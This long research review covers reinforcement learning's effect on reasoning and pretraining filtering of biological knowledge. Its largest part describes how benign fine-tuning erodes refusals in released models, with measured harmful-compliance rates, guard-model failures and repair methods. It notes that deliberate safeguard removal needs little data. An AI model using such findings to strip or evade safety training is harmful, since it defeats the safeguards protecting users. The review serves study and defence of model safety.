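Reinforcement learning might fail to extend the range of problems a model can solve because, with GRPO, the method used in most of these experiments, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most require new reasoning therefore give no training signal.

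In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph path-finding task that their starting model never solved. Finer-grained rewards, bonuses for variety and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps all failed. Adding easier problems to the training set, without changing the algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the original task.

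In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a released model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on problems based on a game about factories that sort robots by coloured tape. They invented a programming notation for the game, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of these problems, the released model had a pass@128 of zero, meaning that it solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. They first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still very rare. They then rewarded only complete solutions. Accuracy seemed almost unchanged for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved every test problem.

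A developer testing this skill before release would have recorded a score of zero, even with 128 attempts per problem. But the skill was narrow, since the training and test problems came from one family, and the model got more help than a verdict of right or wrong. In separate experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and some new combinations of familiar elements, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Partial credit worked here but not in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, perhaps because passing more test cases is a better sign of progress than the partial credit used in that task.

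Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of invented word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

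On problems within the pre-training range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, and the gains extended to harder problems. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the share of the pre-training text made up of problems with a second kind of story. These problems were all of the simplest type, with two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the text or less, later reinforcement learning on that kind of story failed. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The effect of the later training therefore depended on a small part of the pre-training text, and in a factorial analysis most of the gain would count as interaction between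 the two stages.

With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### The dispute in 2026

Experiments in 2026 have found both patterns, sometimes in the same paper. The results below on AIME competition mathematics come from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Those on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solves, come from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

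| Base model | Test | Attempts | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 1 | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 256 | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | BoxNet | 1 | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | BoxNet | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Two smaller studies mostly agree with Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. But accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and the paper concludes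 that sustained training can add some real reasoning ability.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found that reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different strategies a model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that a base model used 3% of the time would be missing from all 16 in about 61% of cases.

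Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights and applied reinforcement learning to saved copies. Applying it directly to a base copy raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When they used supervised fine-tuning first, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered pass@32 slightly.

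This can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because their mathematics models also went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may come from the number of attempts, since many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than 32 to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pre-training data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large.

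Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the outcome depends on whether the model can already carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even in 64 attempts.

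Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the three models. Qu then gave new copies 100 worked examples of combinations. For Qwen3-1.7B, the examples raised pass@1 to only 6.4%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.2% and raised pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, learned to combine the operations without examples because its true starting ability was slightly above zero. Training records show that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began.

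A few successes therefore seem to matter more than mastery of the separate steps. Qu concedes that measuring the steps may not improve predictions once we know how often the model produces complete solutions. The tasks are also artificial, and listing all the steps that a real mathematical problem requires is much harder.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition makes expansion almost impossible, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer short enough to fit. (Many experiments discard the least likely tokens, which makes some answers impossible.) Qu instead asks whether a model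 succeeds often enough for someone to find the solution within a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, going from one success in a million attempts to one in two is a new ability in practice, even if it is mathematically amplification.

Changing only a few words can produce a large improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base write answers, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. But a fixed rule that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model also uses often, reduced accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Copying the trained model's words evidently doesn't reproduce its skill at knowing when to stop and check.

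These experiments used models of up to 32 billion weights and fairly short training, so they don't show the limit of what large developers can achieve with reinforcement learning. They do give evaluators a reason to allow many attempts when they test a model before release, because Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k broadly predicted its score after reinforcement learning. A score of zero is less informative, since Qu's Gemma model and Sun, Cao and colleagues' released model both started at zero and improved greatly.

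### Knowledge missing from pre-training

A model can improve a skill by trial and error, but it can't find out what happened in a particular experiment that way. If the facts were missing from pre-training, someone has to supply them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training would protect models with open weights.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. From the training data for some of them, they removed documents about biology that might be relevant to biological weapons. The stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, removing 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in mid-training. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep harmless mid-training documents that the list had flagged. The filtering took less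 than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result mainly with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added in post-training. Other researchers have usually broken such post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps.

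For a customer, 300 million tokens is a lot of specialised text, but it is only about 0.05% of the text used in the models' earlier training. The experiment shows that adding missing knowledge takes far more training than removing a refusal, but it doesn't rule out that a well-funded group with more text could succeed. The models were also small, and training stopped when the unfiltered one answered about half the questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right, so there was limited room to see a difference.

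Filtering also left the models' ability to read and reason intact, so they could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. A post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text gave some protection against this. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. A test of what a model can recall may therefore underestimate what it can do with a search engine.

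Fine-tuning on a smaller scale can also teach new facts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented claims about baking, and the models learned them. But Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that match what they already know. As models learn the unfamiliar facts, they also become more likely to answer other questions falsely. A company that wants a model to know its latest prices may do better to put them in the prompt.

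### The worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level the company classed as "High" risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

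This was a much better basis for the decision than a test of the original weights alone. But comparing gpt-oss with other models doesn't measure how much fine-tuning added to it. The estimate also depends on how hard one team tried with the methods of 2025. In Sun, Cao and colleagues' experiment, the model made no visible progress for 450 steps, and anyone who had given up during that time would have concluded that it couldn't learn the task. A worst-case estimate of this kind is a lower bound, and it may need revising as training methods improve, because nobody can recall the released weights.

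### Skills lost along the way

Fine-tuning for one skill can weaken others. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered average scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points. Training on many different solutions to each problem, instead of one, didn't prevent the loss. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the general scores almost unchanged, as predicted by the theories that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers.

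When the researchers averaged the updates from both methods at every step, the model kept its general abilities and had a higher pass@32 than with any other method that used one solution per problem. But its pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

Reinforcement learning can also damage skills outside the training task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that, on many tasks outside mathematics, the same mathematics training improved one of two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and the released Gemma-3-12B-IT, and made the other worse. The paper's explanation is that training strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems, and that this carries over to tasks the model treats as similar. Performance on another task improves if the task needs one of those strategies and falls if it needs one they have displaced. Customers therefore can't assume that a method which preserved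 one model's skills will preserve another's.

A model that scores lower on a task after fine-tuning may still have the skill. Sun and Dredze report that fine-tuned models got worse at tasks outside their training data, but also became more sensitive to the wording of the test prompts, especially if they had less pre-training. Some apparent forgetting may therefore come from an unfamiliar prompt. Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest checking whether a few examples of the old task bring the skill back much faster than the model first learned it, as they should if the skill is still there.

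## Experiments on safety loss when released models are fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can weaken a released model's refusals even if none of the new examples is harmful. Researchers measure this by fine-tuning released models on ordinary data and comparing how the models respond to harmful requests before and after. People can also remove safeguards deliberately, with even less data, but accidental damage is easier to miss because nobody intended it.

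### Ordinary instruction data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this loss of safety in Llama 2 7B Chat and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions, and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the developers prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that got a 5.

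| Released model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers trained the models for only one pass through the data and, for Llama, used the official recommended settings. Safety consistently declined more on requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than in the other categories, so a customer who tests only a few kinds of harmful request could miss much of the damage.

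The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Customers often change the system prompt and the weights together, so they have to test the original model with the new prompt as well to separate the two effects.

### Which data do the damage

Fine-tuning on some ordinary data hardly affects refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 derivatives of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Three of their five datasets contain general instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code Alpaca, which covers programming). The other two each cover one task, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical questions (MedQA). They counted refusals as weakened if the harmful-compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points.

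Fine-tuning with LoRA on 1,600 examples from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 derivatives of the seven main models. Dolly weakened them in 18 and Code Alpaca in 15. The median rise in the rate of compliance with harmful requests was 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code Alpaca. The mathematics and medical data mostly changed the rate by only a few points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank, and still refused after training on GSM8K. After training on Alpaca, its answer began "Plan the heist".

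One likely reason is that the assistant in a general instruction set does whatever the user asks, and the requests often resemble harmful ones in form. That can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. The rate also varied with the random seed. Three runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a customer who tests one derivative can't assume that the next run will give the same result.

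Full fine-tuning weakened safety more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the three instruction sets, it complied with 34% to 59% with LoRA and 53.5% to 84.4% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs changed only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens. Results also differed between released models. Ministral 8B complied with 24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and up to 92% afterwards, while no derivative of Qwen3-32B exceeded 22%. These models differ in size, design and pre-training as well as in their developers' safety training, so the comparison can't show which kind of safety training best survives fine-tuning.

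### How few examples are enough

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, varied the safety training itself. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and trained one copy of each on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000. Each example paired a harmful prompt with a refusal written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned all the versions on Alpaca, passing through the data five times. The results for Llama are averages over two seeds:

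| | Before | 100 examples, full | 5,000 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, developer's safety training only | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Harmful compliance, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Harmful compliance, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| MMLU score, developer's safety training only | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 | 68.2 | 65.3 |

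Full fine-tuning on 100 examples reduced safety about as much as using 5,000. With LoRA, safety fell much less with few examples, and the reduction grew with the amount of data.

Refusal seems to be a behaviour that a little training can switch on or off, so the number of examples used to install it is a poor guide to how long it will last. A hundred ordinary Alpaca examples undid the effect of 10,000 safety examples, but the Alpaca training used a learning rate 2.5 times as high (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). Installing refusals took only 256 safety examples, which brought harmful compliance down from 6.2% to zero. Restoring them took even fewer. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Judged by these repairs, a safety example would be 10 to 100 times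 as powerful as an Alpaca example, whereas the first comparison makes safety training look extremely weak.

After full fine-tuning on 100 examples of Alpaca or Dolly, the models with 10,000 extra safety examples complied between 5 and 26 points less often than those with 256. But in all four comparisons, the models with 256 extra examples were less safe than those with none. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how well safety survives it. Huang and colleagues found that models lose safety faster after learning a narrow range of refusals. If the 256 refusals were very similar, that may explain why those models did worse than the ones with none, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

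The course of the loss during training is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how its weights moved. They first trained separate copies of the model to be safer or more harmful, which gave them a "safety" direction and two "danger" directions in the space of weights. If Δθ is the change in the weights so far and V is one of these directions, the movement along it is

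p = ⟨Δθ, V⟩ / ‖V‖

Movement along the danger directions grew steadily during fine-tuning, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As movement along the danger directions rose from 0 to 6, the safety score that a separate model assigned fell only from about 5 to 4. That movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.

Pushing the original model's weights along the danger directions also made it less safe. However, the researchers made the danger directions with SFT and the safety direction with DPO. Any two SFT runs may move the weights in partly similar ways, so some of the drift towards "danger" could be an effect of SFT in general. The late collapse resembles the accelerating loss in Springer and colleagues' geometric account. But in Cao and colleagues' runs, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training steps,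 so stopping early is not a reliable protection.

### Training settings

Some of the safety loss may come from overly aggressive training settings. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), that attributes much of the loss to such settings, and their own results partly support this. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by more than 13 points, and 5,000 examples lowered it to 28, close to the 25 expected from guessing. With LoRA, 100 examples left the MMLU score almost unchanged, and the model complied with fewer harmful requests than before.

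A general loss of capability can't explain all the results, though. Qwen2.5's MMLU score fell by less than 5 points after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, but its harmful-compliance rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, while its MMLU score was only 3 points lower.

Lower learning rates generally reduce safety loss. Qi and colleagues found that a higher rate and smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each update) generally made it worse. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005, and recommends a lower rate as a simple protection.

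*DataRx* (2026) compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 in three models fine-tuned for particular tasks. The higher rate reduced safety much more on most tasks, but it also usually gave better accuracy on the task, which gives customers a reason to choose it. The version of Mistral tested, which had the weakest safety training of the three, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate.

Findings differ on whether longer fine-tuning makes models more harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that Qi and colleagues found models slightly less harmful after five passes through the data than after one, while another team found that harmfulness generally rose with more passes. Most teams run each experiment only once, so random seeds may explain some of these differences.

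### A preregistered test in four languages

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested whether the loss is just a side effect of disturbing the weights. They used LoRA to fine-tune Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They used three random seeds and registered their main predictions before running two of those seeds. They tested the model on 291 harmful prompts in each training language and in Swahili, plus 250 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts per language (249 in Swahili). They scored the answers with Qwen3Guard, a guard model (one trained to label text as safe or unsafe).

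| Language | Harmful prompts with flagged answers, before | Change after fine-tuning (points) | Change in refusals of harmful prompts | Change in flagged answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9* | −5.3 | +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | −10.3 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | −8.1 | +7.5 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3* | −9.3 | +2.5* |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

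A customer who checked only the English answers for harm would have found nothing wrong. Checking only the training languages could also miss harm, because Korean answers became just as harmful when the researchers left Korean out of the training data.

The control experiment replaced the fine-tuning update with random changes of the same size in every part of the model that LoRA had altered. Two random updates changed the share of flagged Korean answers by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero, while the real update from the same seed raised it by 14.1 points. The size of the weight change therefore can't explain the loss, so its direction must matter. But the random updates also left the model's score on ordinary tasks unchanged, so the control doesn't show that fine-tuning harms safety more than it harms other abilities.

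Fine-tuning lowered the general task score from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale of 1 to 7. To test whether safety would also fall after training that clearly worked, Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries improved by 8 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, partly because they became shorter. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged still rose by 4.5 points, though this time the guard did not flag more harmless Korean prompts than before. The general task score also fell again.

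The share of Korean answers that were flagged still rose by 11 to 21 points when the learning rate or the length of training was halved or doubled. The rise was largest with half the training and smallest with twice as much, though each setting had only one seed.

### How far to trust automatic judges

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure a change correctly if it makes the same mistakes before and after. Suppose that a share h of answers is really harmful, and that the judge misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share it flags is then

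h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

A fine-tuned model can look less safe than it is if the judge wrongly flags more of its answers. If 5% of answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the judge flags all of them, a rise in its false-alarm rate from 2% to 7% increases the total share of flagged answers from 6.9% to 11.7%. Fine-tuning could raise the false-alarm rate by changing the style or length of the answers.

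Something similar probably happened with Tiny Aya, because the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose, by 5.5 points. Subtracting that from the 12.7-point rise leaves 7.2 points. This correction is crude, since the harmless prompts are designed to look dangerous and a model that refuses less will answer more of them.

Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore asked people to read Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. One author read three sets of answers, two of them from Tiny Aya, and found no significant rise in unsafe answers in any set. Three native speakers from outside the team each found a significant rise, of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, while the guard measured 14.1 points for the same seed. The loss of safety is therefore probably real but smaller than the guard's results suggested.

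Even the human readers disagreed about a second released model, Granite 4.1 3B. The guard flagged 19.2% of its Korean answers before fine-tuning and 40.3% after, but only two of the four readers detected a rise. The author judged 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after, while an outside reader judged 9 of 75 unsafe before and 14 of 75 after. Testers apparently need to agree on what an unsafe answer is before asking whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe.

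The researchers required an automatic judge to match human labels on at least 80% of answers in a language. In Korean, Qwen3Guard just met this threshold, matching 24 of 30, while the three alternatives matched 18, 20 and 22. Qwen3Guard fell short of the threshold in Swahili.

Cao and colleagues used two language models as judges, which agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA and 93.3% after full fine-tuning. No person labelled the answers, so both judges could be wrong even where they agree. False alarms probably don't explain a rise from 0.7% to 59%, but they could easily explain a rise of five percentage points.

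### What a lower refusal rate means

A derivative that refuses less often might no longer recognise harmful requests, or it might recognise them and answer anyway. To test which, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each released model's hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes to its derivatives without retraining them.

At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 derivatives. At the last token before the answer, derivatives with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, and the others kept 87%. The derivatives therefore still encode whether a request is harmful, but the state from which they start their answers has changed. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

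The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, even in the released models. The derivatives with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of those requests.

Guo and colleagues tried to show what causes the change in behaviour by copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first position of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the model calculates its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would transfer nearly any preference. A model often went on to refuse when the researchers started its answer with words such as "I'm sorry", which is better evidence that the ability to refuse survives. Starting the answer this way reduced harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples.

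Fewer refusals need not mean more usable harmful content. In the four-language test, Swahili refusals fell by 9.3 points with no detected rise in flagged answers, though the guard was less reliable in Swahili. Guo and colleagues' Llama model still counted as complying with 71% of harmful requests when its MMLU score was close to what guessing would give, and a model that has lost so much knowledge can't give much expert help. Cao and colleagues' models wrote at most 128 tokens per answer, which is enough to show whether a model starts to comply but often too few to show whether its instructions would work.

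Qi and colleagues say that their fine-tuned models kept their abilities, but acknowledge that their scores ignore how much damage an answer could do. A harmful-compliance rate mainly measures whether a model will try to help with a harmful request. The same loss of refusals is therefore more serious in a model with more dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of pre-training data limits that knowledge, which refusal tests don't measure.

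Guard models are an extreme case. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero, but none of its answers gave harmful help. They were all ambiguous, meaning they matched neither the keywords for refusing nor those for complying. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%.

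The test used only 20 harmful prompts, and WildGuard went from refusing seven of them to refusing one. Its low starting rate also suggests that refusal is an odd test for a model whose job is to label text, and a company would be more likely to fine-tune a guard on labelling examples than on general instructions. Still, a guard that stops giving clear verdicts is a serious failure even if it never writes anything harmful, because it may let dangerous requests through to the model behind it.

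### Preventing and repairing the loss

The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 of them to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Adding about 3% safety examples was enough to make the models much safer, with no clear loss on general benchmarks. However, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples mistook more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, for dangerous ones.

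The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide...") more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions. A customer should therefore phrase safety examples the way users will phrase their requests.

Bianchi and colleagues started from the original LLaMA, which had no safety training, so their result concerns whether fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse, not whether it can preserve existing refusals. Qi and colleagues got a weaker result with the released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%. Both rates are far above the model's 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

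More recent methods constrain the training itself. SafeGrad compares each update with one that would preserve the model's refusals and removes the part that conflicts. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared it with simply mixing in five copies of 47 refusals that the released model had written. These are averages over two seeds:

| Version of Tiny Aya | Flagged Korean answers | Refusals of harmless English prompts | Training time |
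|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 5.2% | 9.6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 79 minutes |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 88 minutes |
| Refusals mixed in | 6.2% | 15.0% | 82 minutes |

Mixing in refusals came closest to the released model's share of flagged answers, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. SafeGrad left more of the damage but kept refusals of harmless requests near their original level. Both methods used examples from the same benchmark as the test, though with different prompts, so both may do worse on other kinds of request. No person read either method's answers, and part of mixing's advantage may come from how the guard responds to explicit refusals.

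Hossain and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a guard model's hidden states from moving along directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. After training with this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of 20 harmful prompts (75%), compared with 17 for the original model. The method requires running the original model alongside the new one during training.

Most constraints meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning limit the average loss of safety. A small average loss can mean that every answer got slightly worse, or that 2% of requests went from firm refusal to full compliance. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often safety gets worse instead. It reports fewer such failures and better performance on the new task than standard methods.

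Filtering the training data helps less. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. With one ranking method, models still complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With another method, the range was 62% to 71%, and one model complied more often than it did with random examples.

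Customers can also repair a model's safety after fine-tuning it. Guo and colleagues did this with the least data, 10 to 50 safety examples. General benchmark scores mostly didn't fall much, although one model lost more than 10 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Those benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired model refuses requests it should answer.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, collect more than thirty methods and compare what each kind requires:

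| Approach | What the user needs | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the weights | The damaged model and reference models from before and after safety training | Seconds, with no further training |
| Constrained fine-tuning | The original model and the fine-tuning data | Hours, and the user must repeat the fine-tuning |
| Unlearning | Examples of what to forget and what to keep | More training, and light fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back |
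| Steering | Access to the hidden states while the model runs | No repaired weights, so the correction must run with every answer |

Someone who holds the weights can use any of these methods. A customer of a closed fine-tuning service usually controls only the data, so mixing in safety examples may be the only option. Choosing between methods is also hard because most teams have tested their own method on their own damaged model with their own judge. Seth and colleagues use seven safety tests instead of one, and report refusals of harmless requests separately because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the safety tests.

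## Observations of commercial models over time

In the experiments on safety loss, researchers chose the new training data and kept a copy of the original model. Users of a commercial service such as ChatGPT can do neither, and the service may change while its name stays the same. Outsiders can measure behavioural drift by sending the same prompts on two dates and comparing the answers, but they usually depend on the developer to learn the cause.

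### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered these versions to programmers under their dates, so the comparison doesn't concern a secret change. It does show how far a service can move in three months under one name. These are some of the results:

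| Task (number of questions) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct (1,000) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, correct (500) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Medical licensing exam, correct (340) | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Opinion polls, answered (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
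| Sensitive questions, answered directly (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Programs that ran as written and passed their tests (50) | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues found that 27% of answers to the opinion questions differed between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, which is more than random variation can explain. When they asked the same version the questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

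But some of the drops in score have little to do with ability. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, although the prompt asked for code only, so the testing site couldn't run them. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. Software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would still have stopped working.

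The happy-number task asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers lay in a short interval and told it to think step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 wrote about 2,160 characters per answer in March and 10 in June. Without the instruction to think step by step, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had largely stopped working through the problem when asked to.

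### Prime numbers and default answers

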